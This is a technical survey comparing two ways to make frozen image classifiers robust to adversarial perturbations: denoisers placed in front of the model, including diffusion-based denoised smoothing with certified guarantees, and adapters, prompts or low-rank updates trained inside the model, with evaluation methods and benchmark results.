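# Making frozen models robust: denoisers in front of the model versus adapters inside it

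## Frozen models and the two places to add a defense

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer even when someone deliberately alters its input. Much of the research on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes. The most direct way to make a classifier robust is to train the whole network for robustness, but this takes a lot of computation when the network is large. Two other designs need less and leave the network's original weights unchanged. One puts a second network, a denoiser, in front of the classifier to clean each image. The other adds a small number of new weights inside the classifier and trains only those.

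### Adversarial examples

Take a classifier f and an image x whose correct label is y. An adversarial example is an altered image x + δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the perturbation, the list of changes to the pixel values, and ε is the largest perturbation size the attacker may use, which must be small enough that the picture still shows the same thing. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) note in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* that modern classifiers often drop to nearly 0% accuracy at ε = 0.5, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

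That figure uses the ℓ2 norm, the Euclidean length of δ. Many attacks use the ℓ∞ norm instead, which is the largest change to any single value. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and a perturbation that changes every one of them by 4/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. A guarantee up to an ℓ2 length of 0.5 does not cover that perturbation.

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" and reported that examples made to fool one network often fool others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images. An attacker can therefore prepare an image on one network and use it against another.

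*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why such small changes matter. Suppose a unit multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by εmn. With 150,528 inputs, m = 0.01 and a shift of one gray level (1/255), the sum grows by about 5.9. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move the sum by about 0.015. Because the attacker's shifts all push the sum in the same direction, a network can tolerate random noise of a given size and still fail against an attack of that size.

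### Why an owner may leave the model unchanged

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote down what robust training involves. The trainer looks for the weights θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the loss L is a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum is itself an attack, so the trainer has to attack the network throughout training. They also found that withstanding strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying ordinary images does, so retraining a model at its present size may not suffice.

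Cost is only one reason to avoid retraining a model. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) describes a company that sells image classification and does not want to maintain a robust model beside its ordinary one, because it would have to evaluate and validate each separately. It also describes a customer who cannot retrain the model because they have no access to its weights, only to an API that accepts images and returns labels.

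Storage matters too when one model serves many purposes. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, give the example of GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights. A hundred fully retrained copies would take up about 35 terabytes, while one shared copy with a hundred small updates would take up about 354 gigabytes.

### The two designs

Write f(x; W) for the frozen model with its original weights W. The two defended systems are then

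- f(D(x); W), with a trained denoiser D in front, and
- f(x; W + BA), with trained matrices B and A inside.

In the denoiser design, the denoiser D takes an image and returns another of the same size, which the frozen model then classifies. Training changes only the weights of D. Together, D and the model form a single function from image to label, called the composed network.

The second design, the low-rank update or LoRA, adapts one weight matrix W at a time by adding the product of two smaller matrices, B and A. A layer that computed Wx now computes Wx + BAx. If W is d × k, then B is d × r and A is r × k, with r much smaller than d or k. For a square matrix of side 12,288, as in GPT-3, W has about 151 million entries, while B and A at r = 4 have 98,304 in total. Hu and colleagues start B at zero, so BA is also zero and training begins with the frozen model's exact behavior. *BaLoRA* (2026)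 describes the same starting point. After training, the owner can add BA to W, which keeps the network at its original size, and can subtract it later to recover the original model.

Adapters in the narrower sense are small extra modules between the existing layers. They also leave W unchanged, but the owner cannot merge them into it, so they add steps every time the model runs.

"Frozen" means something slightly different in the two cases. A denoiser changes the images the model receives but leaves the model itself the same. With an update inside the model, the original weights are still stored unchanged, but the model computes a different function, on ordinary images as well as attacked ones. Both designs require some revalidation, because either one changes the system people use. They differ more in the access they require. A customer who uses the model through an API can put a denoiser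 in front of it, but can't insert BA into weights that the provider keeps.

### How researchers measure robustness with attacks

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that the defended system classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly when a stated attack perturbs them by up to a stated size. Most of the robust accuracy figures come from two attacks.

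Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + s · sign(∇L)), where ∇L is the gradient, the direction in which the loss grows fastest, s is the step size, and Π moves the result back within the allowed perturbation size. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from many random starting points, found that the runs ended at similar loss values, and conjectured that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better.

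*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. The other two are different kinds of attack, one of which needs no gradients. Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as the minimal test for any new defense, but do not consider it the ultimate attack.

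The caution is sensible because measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound. An image counts as robust when the attack fails on it, but a better attack may succeed. When Croce and Hein retested more than 50 published models, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as the attack algorithm. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the weights of every part of the system. An oblivious attack ignores the defense and targets only the frozen model. Against a denoiser, the attacker searches for a δ that raises the loss of f(x + δ; W), then submits x + δ to a system that computes f(D(x + δ); W). Against a low-rank update, the attacker optimizes δ against W, but the system runs on W + BA. An adaptive attack targets the whole defended system and accounts for how the defense works.

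The oblivious attack is a very weak test, because any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, explain that Carlini had helped define the category only to study an extremely weak attacker and to show that some defenses fail even against that attacker. Defenses in front of a model are prone to failing against attackers who account for them, because their designers typically train them on examples computed against the model alone, as *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) points out.

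In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) apply Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. The defender may keep a secret only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract, such as random numbers newly drawn for each input. They also warn that an attack is not adaptive just because the attacker has full knowledge of the defense. A defense can distort the gradients so that a standard attack with default settings fails, even though the adversarial examples all still exist and an attacker can find them by changing the loss function or using queries.

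### Randomized smoothing

Failed attacks cannot prove that a system is robust. The US standards agency NIST (2025) observes that many defenses were adopted because they appear to work in practice, without a security proof, and that new attacks may break them. Randomized smoothing does have a proof, and it matters here because it can use either of the two designs.

The method turns any base classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

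g(x) = the class c with the highest P[f(x + η) = c], where η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.

In practice, one adds independent random noise to every pixel value, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the class with the most votes. Let p_A be the probability of the winning class under this noise and p_B that of the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

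R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the certified radius is R = 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64. Within that radius, an attacker could change one pixel value by about 163 of its 255 levels, or a thousand values by about 5 levels each. The radius grows to 1.16 when p_A = 0.99 and p_B = 0.01, and shrinks to 0.13 when p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.4.

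The two-class case shows where the formula comes from. Moving the image from x to x + δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. We know only that f assigns class A to a share p_A of the original cloud. The worst classifier consistent with this has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with class A on the side the cloud is leaving. For that classifier, class A's share of the moved cloud is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example, a shift of 0.64 is 1.28 standard deviations of the noise, just enough to lower the share from 0.9 to 0.5.

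This argument holds regardless of how f works internally. f may be a composed network f(D(x); W) or an adapted model f(x; W + BA), and the attacker may know every weight. The theorem does not cover perturbations longer than R, and Cohen and colleagues show that no larger radius can be proved from p_A and p_B alone.

The standard procedure estimates p_A, because nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network. It uses 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to compute a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. If the bound does not exceed one half, the procedure abstains. The number of copies also limits the radius, because even a unanimous vote cannot prove that p_A equals 1. At 99.9% confidence, the largest possible radius is about 1.5σ with 100 copies, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

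Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, it is a lower bound on accuracy under the worst-case ℓ2 attack of size up to r, whereas robust accuracy measured with PGD or AutoAttack is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst-case attack. Comparing one defense's certified accuracy with another's robust accuracy therefore puts the certified defense at a disadvantage.

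### Why an ordinary classifier fails under this noise

The radius is only useful if f recognizes noisy images, and the noise is heavy. At σ = 0.5, its standard deviation is half the distance from black to white. A noisy copy of a 224 × 224 color image typically lies at an ℓ2 distance of about 194 from the original, some 300 times the certified radius in the example. Cohen and colleagues point out that noisy and natural images practically don't overlap at such distances. Ordinary training uses only natural images, so the classifier doesn't learn to label the noisy copies correctly. The correct class then gets few votes, and the smoothed classifier abstains, certifies a tiny radius or returns a wrong label.

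*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes smoothing as applicable to any classifier without modification, which is true of the theorem. In practice, *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) notes that a nontrivial certificate requires a base model that can cope with noise, typically through training on noisy images.

A frozen model can't be trained on noisy images, but each design offers a way around this. Adapters or low-rank updates inside the model can learn to recognize noisy images. Alternatively, a denoiser D can remove the noise first, so that each vote becomes f(D(x + η); W). Salman and colleagues named this second method denoised smoothing, and *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses it with diffusion models, image generators that learn by removing noise, as D. The denoiser's job is fairly easy because it removes Gaussian noise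 that the defender added at a known strength. A purifier, by contrast, is a denoiser meant to remove the adversarial perturbation itself, which the attacker chose and can change once the purifier is known.

The choice of where to add a defense depends on four questions. How robust is the defended system, as measured by adaptive attacks or certified guarantees? How much accuracy does it lose on clean images? How many trainable parameters, how much training and how much time per image does the defense require? If the owner replaces the model or runs several, will the same denoiser or adapter still work?

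## How a denoiser in front of a frozen classifier is trained

Training a denoiser requires pairs of clean and corrupted images and a loss that measures how well the denoiser repairs each corrupted image. The corruption can be an adversarial perturbation or random noise. The loss can compare the repaired and clean images pixel by pixel, or compare the frozen classifier's responses to them.

### Comparing pixels

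The standard loss is the mean squared error,

L_MSE = E ‖D(x + η) − x‖₂²,

where η is the corruption and the average runs over training images and draws of η. Each training step corrupts an image, runs the denoiser and changes D's weights so that the output moves closer to the original. The frozen classifier plays no part in this. The images need no labels, and even a customer who only has an API can train such a denoiser.

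Some pixel errors affect the classifier far more than others. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) encountered this problem in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, where they tried to protect Inception V3, a standard image classifier. They worked with ImageNet, a collection of over a million labeled photographs in 1,000 classes. They made 210,000 adversarial images from 30,000 originals by attacking several networks, with changes of up to 16 of the 255 gray levels. Their main denoiser was a U-net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and enlarges it again, with shortcuts that carry fine detail across. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts the estimate from the image.

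The denoiser was first trained to minimize the absolute, rather than squared, pixel differences between its output and the clean image. Against perturbations of 16 gray levels, it removed more than 60% of the average pixel error, but the classifier got only 13.8% of the images right, compared with 14.4% without a denoiser. A cruder denoiser left more than twice as much pixel error but raised accuracy to 36.7%.

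Liao and colleagues then measured how much the repaired images differed from the clean ones at each layer of the classifier. The small remaining error grew from layer to layer, and at the top it was nearly as large as the effect of the original attack. This growth, which they call error amplification, fits the weighted-sum argument of Goodfellow and colleagues that a perturbation can shrink a lot and still do harm if what remains points in the attacker's direction.

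### Comparing the classifier's responses

Their remedy was to move the comparison inside the classifier. Write f_l(x) for the output of the classifier's layer l, and x* for the adversarial version of x. The new loss is

L = ‖f_l(D(x*)) − f_l(x)‖₁,

the sum of absolute differences between the two sets of outputs. One version takes l to be the last convolutional layer, whose outputs describe the features in the image. Another takes the logits, the raw class scores that the network turns into probabilities. A further variant drops the comparison and uses the ordinary classification loss with the true label. The gradient passes through the classifier on its way to the denoiser, but the classifier's own weights stay fixed, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) also specifies in describing the method.

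The change of loss made a dramatic difference with the same U-net:

| Training loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4 gray levels | Accuracy at 16 gray levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% |
| Pixels | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% |
| Features | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| Logits | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% |
| True labels | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% |

The denoiser also generalized to classes it had not been trained on. When Liao and colleagues trained one on 750 of the classes and tested it on the other 250, it raised accuracy under perturbations of 4 gray levels from 15.4% to 73.9%.

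The logit-trained denoiser outputs images with more pixel noise than the adversarial images it receives. It reduces the adversarial pattern but also adds its own pattern, which pushes the classifier back toward the right answer. This is a reason for caution, because an attacker who knows the denoiser can look for inputs on which it doesn't add the helpful pattern.

The figures in the table come from tests against a much weaker attacker. Liao and colleagues called these attacks white-box, but acknowledged in a footnote that "oblivious" was the proper term because they had computed the perturbations without the denoiser. A version of the defense won first place among 107 teams in a 2017 competition, where it faced attacks submitted by other teams. Athalye and Carlini later broke the defense by attacking the denoiser and classifier together.

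### Removing known noise instead of an unknown attack

In denoised smoothing, the denoiser receives x + δ + η, where x is the original image, δ is the attacker's perturbation, and η is Gaussian noise added by the defender. The denoiser only has to remove η, so δ may remain in its output. δ is much smaller than η. At σ = 0.25, the noise on a 224 × 224 color image has a typical ℓ2 length of about 97, while δ might have a length of 0.5.

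A denoiser is much easier to train well on Gaussian noise than on adversarial examples. Adversarial training examples cover only the attacks that the designer thought of, and a new attack can look different. With Gaussian noise, the designer can draw as many training examples as needed from the same noise distribution that the denoiser will face in use. An attacker can change the input to which the noise is added but can't change the noise itself.

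The smoothing theorem holds for any base classifier, so the certificate covers the whole composed network, including the denoiser. If the noise were added after the denoiser, the certificate would cover changes to the denoiser's output, which is not what the attacker controls. A poor denoiser leads to fewer correct votes and smaller certified radii, but it can't make a certificate false.

Sampling error can make a certificate false. *LipNeXt* (2026), which pursues guarantees that do not depend on sampling, argues that even a false-certificate rate below 0.1% is too high for security-critical uses.

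The winning label needs a large majority of the votes, though. If the runner-up gets all the votes that the winner doesn't, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A). To certify a radius of 0.5 at σ = 0.25, the composed network must therefore give the same label to about 97.7% of noisy copies. At σ = 0.5, 84.1% is enough, but each copy is harder to recognize. Certification therefore depends heavily on the quality of the denoiser, which makes the choice of training loss important again.

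### The stability objective

Salman and colleagues compared mean squared error with what they call the stability objective:

L_stab = E[ −log F(D(x + η))_c ], with c = f(x).

Here f(x) is the label that the frozen classifier gives to the clean image, and F is the same classifier with its output left as probabilities, so that F(·)_c is the probability of class c. One training step goes as follows:

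1. Run the frozen classifier on the clean image x and record its label c.
2. Add Gaussian noise to x, denoise the result and run the classifier on it.
3. Compute the loss, which is small when the classifier gives c a high probability.
4. Trace the gradient of the loss back through the classifier to the denoiser, and update only the denoiser's weights.

The last step requires access to the classifier's weights or to a substitute classifier that the owner can use for training. No step requires true labels, so when the classifier mislabels a clean image, training teaches the denoiser to preserve the mistake. This hardly matters in practice, since Salman and colleagues got about the same certified accuracy with true labels.

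They tested the method with ResNet-50, a common convolutional classifier, on ImageNet, and with the related ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten classes. The table gives certified accuracy when they had full access to the classifier's weights. "Trained on noise" is the method of Cohen and colleagues, who train the classifier itself on noisy images and need no denoiser.

| Radius | ImageNet: no denoiser | ImageNet: denoiser | ImageNet: trained on noise | CIFAR-10: no denoiser | CIFAR-10: denoiser | CIFAR-10: trained on noise |
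|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32% | 50% | 62% | 7% | 56% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 4% | 33% | 52% | 3% | 41% | 45% |
| 0.75 | 2% | 20% | 45% | 0% | 28% | 31% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 14% | 39% | 0% | 19% | 21% |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier comes within 2 to 4 points of retraining the classifier. On ImageNet the gap at radius 0.5 is 19 points, and at radius 1.0 the denoiser reaches little more than a third of the retrained model's certified accuracy. (Later papers list the noise-trained ResNet-50 at 49% rather than 52% for radius 0.5, which narrows the gap only slightly.)

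Part of the difference may come from the training. On CIFAR-10, Salman and colleagues got the best results from denoisers trained from scratch on the stability objective. These beat denoisers trained on mean squared error alone and denoisers trained first on mean squared error and then on the stability objective. On ImageNet, training from scratch on the stability objective took too much computation, so they used the two-stage version, which again beat mean squared error alone. Memory limits also restricted them to a single denoiser design on ImageNet. These experiments don't show how much of the ImageNet gap a longer training run would have closed.

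The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet comparisons also differ in training length. On CIFAR-10, stability training from scratch made 600 passes through the training images, while training on mean squared error made 90, with 20 more for the two-stage version. On ImageNet, the stability stage added 20 passes to only 5 with mean squared error. Some of the advantage may therefore come from longer training and not from the objective.

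The denoisers that helped the classifier most did not produce the best-looking images, which was also true of the denoisers of Liao and colleagues. Stability training left strange artifacts in the images that were absent after training with mean squared error.

### Using a diffusion model as the denoiser

Carlini and colleagues found that one could skip training a denoiser and use an existing diffusion model instead. Diffusion models remove Gaussian noise, and organizations had already trained large ones to generate images. Kyungmin Lee had tried a similar idea in 2021 and certified 41% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5. Carlini and colleagues attribute this modest result to the quality of the diffusion models available at the time.

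During training, a diffusion model receives images with many different amounts of noise. A timestep t sets the amount:

x_t = √α_t · x + √(1 − α_t) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α_t falls from near 1 toward 0 as t grows. The network receives x_t and t and outputs ε_θ(x_t, t), its estimate of the noise ε. The training loss is the squared error of that estimate. In effect, this is the pixel objective again, applied over a whole range of noise levels.

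Randomized smoothing produces x + ση' instead, where η' also has standard deviation 1 and the image keeps its full weight. To convert one form to the other, multiply x + ση' by √α_t. The image now has the weight that the diffusion model expects, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ√α_t. This must equal √(1 − α_t), which gives

σ² = (1 − α_t)/α_t.

The defender looks up the timestep t* that satisfies this equation. These diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of σ = 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.5 on theirs. Then α_t = 1/(1 + 0.5²) = 0.8, and the defender picks the timestep at which the image has a weight of about 0.89 and the noise about 0.45.

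To denoise, the defender runs the network once and solves the noising equation for x. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, write the result as

x̂ = (x_t* − √(1 − α_t*) · ε_θ(x_t*, t*)) / √α_t*.

This is one-shot denoising. Substituting the noising equation into it shows where the errors come from:

x̂ − x = σ · (ε − ε_θ(x_t*, t*)),

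with σ on the diffusion model's scale. Any mistake in estimating the noise reaches the classifier multiplied by σ. Heavier noise also hides more of the picture, so the estimate itself gets worse. Both effects work against large certified radii, which require a large σ.

#### Why one step can beat many

A diffusion model normally generates a picture in hundreds of small steps. At each step it estimates the clean image, moves part of the way there and adds a little fresh noise. Denoising an image this way gives a sharper picture than a single step does, but Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers recognized the sharper pictures less often. A single step leaves the picture blurry but mostly faithful to the original, while many steps fill in convincing details that were not in the original and sometimes belong to a different class.

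Their explanation is that each addition of fresh noise destroys information about the original image. A further experiment on CIFAR-10 supports this. They replaced the random steps with a sampler that adds no fresh noise and runs the network 35 times per image. At σ = 1.0, a Wide-ResNet correctly classified 53.8% of the images denoised this way, up from 35.8% with one-shot denoising. A vision transformer improved only from 50.8% to 54.0%. The extra steps can't recover information that the noisy image has lost, so they must be putting what is left into a form that the classifiers can use. The transformer had less to gain because it already classified blurry one-shot images more accurately.

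#### Why many noise levels help

Salman and colleagues trained a separate denoiser for each noise level σ, but Carlini and colleagues found that training one denoiser on many levels works better. They trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with different ranges of noise and measured how often a frozen vision transformer recognized images denoised at σ = 0.5. Accuracy was 60.1% after training on σ = 0.5 alone, 68.1% after training on three noise levels, and 72.3% after training on the full range used in ordinary diffusion training. The denoiser trained only on σ = 0.5 also failed almost completely at other noise levels, with 14.5% accuracy at σ = 0.25. A diffusion model trained on the full range therefore gives better results at each level, and the defender can change σ without further training.

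#### Results, and how much is due to the denoiser

On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues put a diffusion model with 552 million weights in front of BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million weights and 88.6% accuracy. They trained neither model for this purpose. At radius 0.5, the combination reached 71.1% certified accuracy, with 82.8% clean accuracy. The best earlier method in their comparison reached 57.0%, and denoised smoothing with a purpose-built denoiser reached 33%. The combination's certified accuracy fell to 54.3% at radius 1.0, 29.5% at radius 2.0 and 13.1% at radius 3.0, where the best classifier trained on noise reached 23.4%.

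Both the denoiser and the classifier changed between the 33% and 71.1% results, so the whole jump can't be credited to the diffusion model. Results on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5 partly separate the two effects, and most of the improvement there came with better classifiers. The stability-trained denoiser with ResNet-110 had reached 41%. Hedayatnia and colleagues put a diffusion denoiser in front of a ResNet-110 and got 45.2%, a gain no larger than the margin of error of their 500-image test. Carlini and colleagues used a diffusion denoiser with stronger classifiers and got 55.7% with a Wide-ResNet and 63.0% with a vision transformer.

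On ImageNet, certified accuracy also depends on the quality of the classifier. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, reran one-shot denoising with a smaller transformer that has 81.35% clean accuracy when used alone. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 61.0%, about 10 points below the 71% for BEiT-large. The defense therefore benefits from an excellent classifier without changing it, but an owner with an older model shouldn't expect to reach 71%.

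### Results from 2025 and 2026

Methods from 2022 are still the usual point of comparison for frozen classifiers. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists two of them, one-shot denoising and DensePure, as the top diffusion-based baselines on ImageNet. DensePure denoises each noisy copy in several random steps, repeats this with new random draws and takes a vote. The paper lists it at 67.0% for radius 1.0 and 42.2% for radius 2.0, compared with 54.3% and 29.5% for one-shot denoising.

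That advantage did not hold when Lei and colleagues ran both methods with their smaller classifier. With five votes per noisy copy, DensePure beat one-shot denoising at radius 0.5 (64.6% against 61.0%) but lost at radius 1.0 (38.4% against 41.4%), and it took 52 minutes to certify one image. With a single vote, it was worse at both radii. This agrees with the finding that random steps lose information and suggests that voting only partly makes up for the loss.

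*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) tests another multi-step method in front of a frozen BEiT-large classifier, at noise levels from 1.0 to 2.0. It describes the same difficulty, that additional denoising steps add more noise. Using five votes instead of one raised certified accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, because voting makes a likely answer nearly certain, whether or not it is correct.

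The highest recent figures come from systems that also train the classifier. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet.

| System | Classifier | Test images | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising, BEiT-large (2022) | Frozen | 1,000 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% |
| One-shot denoising, smaller transformer (2025 rerun) | Frozen | 500 | 61.0% | 41.4% | 21.2% |
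| Denoising and classification in one network (2025) | Trained throughout | 500 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| One-shot denoising, fine-tuned BEiT-v2 base (2025) | Fine-tuned | 100 | 74% | 64% | 40% |

The third row is the method Lei and colleagues propose. They train a single network to give similar internal representations to more and less noisy versions of the same image, and then to classify noisy images directly. At radius 1.0, the method beats their rerun of one-shot denoising by almost 10 points. But it can't protect an existing model, because the owner has to train a new one.

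The last row comes from Hedayatnia and colleagues, who keep the diffusion denoiser fixed and fine-tune the classifier on denoised images that are especially hard to recognize. They report 74% at radius 0.5, but they tested only 100 images, so the margin of error is about 9 points and the result does not clearly exceed the frozen system's 71.1%. A more informative comparison is with the same classifier left frozen, which scored 62% at radius 0.5 and 54% at radius 1.0 in their experiment, so fine-tuning added 12 and 10 points.

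Even the 12 points probably overstate the benefit at the smaller radius. Hedayatnia and colleagues used no noise level below 0.5 on ImageNet, but a frozen classifier does better at that radius with σ = 0.25. Carlini and colleagues got 71.1% with σ = 0.25 and 67.8% with σ = 0.5. The gain at radius 1.0 is easier to trust because Jang, Kim and colleagues reached 60.1% at that radius on 1,000 images by adding a low-rank update to a classifier behind the same kind of denoiser (*Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*, 2024).

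## How adapters and low-rank updates are trained against attacks

The new weights in an adapter or low-rank update can be trained with Gaussian noise for randomized smoothing. The studies below instead train them on adversarial examples, much as Mądry and colleagues train whole networks.

### Where the new weights go

Nearly all of this work uses vision transformers. A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In ViT-B, a common mid-sized version with about 85 million weights, each token has 768 numbers and passes through 12 blocks. A block computes

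z′ = z + Attention(LN(z)), then z″ = z′ + MLP(LN(z′)).

Attention mixes information between tokens using four 768 × 768 matrices. The MLP has two larger matrices and processes each token separately. Layer normalization (LN) brings each token to a standard scale, then applies a learned scale and shift. After the last block, a layer called the classification head turns one special token into class scores. The rest of the network is called the backbone.

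A bottleneck adapter is a small module that changes a token h to

h + W_up · a(W_down · h).

W_down shrinks the token, a is a simple nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result to full size. In *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023) put one adapter after the MLP in every block and shrank the token to an eighth of its size, or 96 numbers. Each adapter then has about 147,000 weights, and the twelve together have about 1.8 million, or 2% of ViT-B.

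A low-rank update adds BAx to the frozen matrix's output Wx. For a 768 × 768 attention matrix and rank 4, B is 768 × 4 and A is 4 × 768, so the update has 6,144 weights and the frozen matrix has 589,824. A reduces the token to four numbers, and B turns them into a change in the output. For every image, this change can only lie in the same four-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional output. Higher ranks loosen this limit but need more weights. At rank 32, updates to three of the four attention matrices and both MLP matrices in every block of ViT-B have 4.7 million weights.

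Learned prompt tokens leave every matrix alone. The defender adds m extra tokens P to the image's own tokens and trains the numbers in them:

f([P, x]), where P is 768 × m.

This is the shallow version. The deep version gives every block its own tokens, P₁ to P₁₂, which means training 92,160 numbers with ten tokens per block. In *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers*, Eskandar, Imtiaz and colleagues (2024) found that deep prompts make the model much more robust than shallow prompts with the same number of trained parameters. They suspect this is because shallow prompts only give extra input to a backbone that is not robust, while deep prompts change what each layer computes.

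In most of these experiments, the researchers move a model from ImageNet to another dataset, so they also train a new classification head. The small update therefore has to learn a new task and robustness at once, whereas the owner of a classifier already in use needs to add only robustness.

### Training only the new weights

Write W for all the frozen weights and φ for all the new ones, including any new head. Adversarial training then solves

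min over φ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; W, φ), y) ].

This is the problem from Mądry and colleagues, except that the trainer can change only φ. The attacker's side is no easier than before, because the loss still depends on the whole network. With the settings that Hua and colleagues use, one training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labeled images and give each one a starting perturbation.
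2. Run the perturbed images through the frozen and new weights together, and trace the gradient of the loss back to the pixels.
3. Move each pixel value by 2/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and limit its total change to 8/255. Do steps 2 and 3 seven times.
4. Hold the finished perturbations fixed, run the images once more, and use the gradient of the loss to update φ. Leave W alone.
5. Discard the perturbations. The next batch gets new ones, computed against the model with its updated φ.

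The attack in steps 2 and 3 has to include the current φ. Perturbations computed against the frozen model alone would be the training equivalent of an oblivious attack, and training on them could produce new weights that defeat those particular perturbations without making the model robust.

Eskandar and colleagues showed that attacks that ignore a model's prompt can make it seem much more robust than it is. The model's gradient is different without the prompt, so these attacks move the pixels in the wrong direction. Prompts trained with earlier methods seemed robust under such attacks, but robust accuracy fell to about 1% when the researchers included the prompt in every gradient step of the attack. Their method also includes the prompt in the attacks used for training. It reached about 40% robust accuracy while training about 1% as many parameters as full fine-tuning.

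### How close small updates come to full training

The most thorough comparison so far is in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* by Wang, Ding and Wang (2026). They started with three transformers that had ordinary ImageNet training: ViT-B, the smaller ViT-S, and Swin-B, which restricts attention to local windows. They trained each one against PGD with changes of up to 8/255, using low-rank updates of rank 32, training of every weight, or their own method, SAFT.

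SAFT adds no modules. It first runs one pass of adversarial training over the data and records the size of each weight's gradient. It then trains only the weights with the largest gradients, about 5% of the total. Each matrix becomes W + S, where S is zero almost everywhere. The model is not strictly frozen, because some of its original weights change, but an owner who keeps a copy of those weights can undo the update, as with BA.

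The table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. LNLoRA is a low-rank update with an extra layer normalization in front. Before adversarial training, every model scored 0% under attack.

| Model and dataset | LoRA | LNLoRA | SAFT | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 79.5 / 38.6 | 79.6 / 39.1 | 82.6 / 41.6 | 85.0 / 41.2 |
| ViT-S, CIFAR-10 | 75.6 / 35.0 | 75.1 / 35.4 | 78.1 / 38.5 | 83.1 / 40.5 |
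| Swin-B, CIFAR-10 | 67.3 / 29.9 | 67.3 / 29.8 | 67.4 / 33.2 | 72.0 / 35.9 |
| ViT-B, CIFAR-100 | 60.8 / 19.8 | 61.1 / 19.8 | 62.6 / 21.8 | 64.1 / 22.6 |
| ViT-B, TinyImageNet | 55.5 / 4.9 | 56.0 / 5.7 | 54.4 / 14.3 | 58.8 / 14.9 |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and TinyImageNet has 200 classes of downsized ImageNet pictures. SAFT beats the low-rank methods under AutoAttack in every row and trains fewer weights (3.1 million against 4.7 million for LoRA on ViT-B). The ranking is the same under two versions of PGD and under CW, an attack that uses a different loss.

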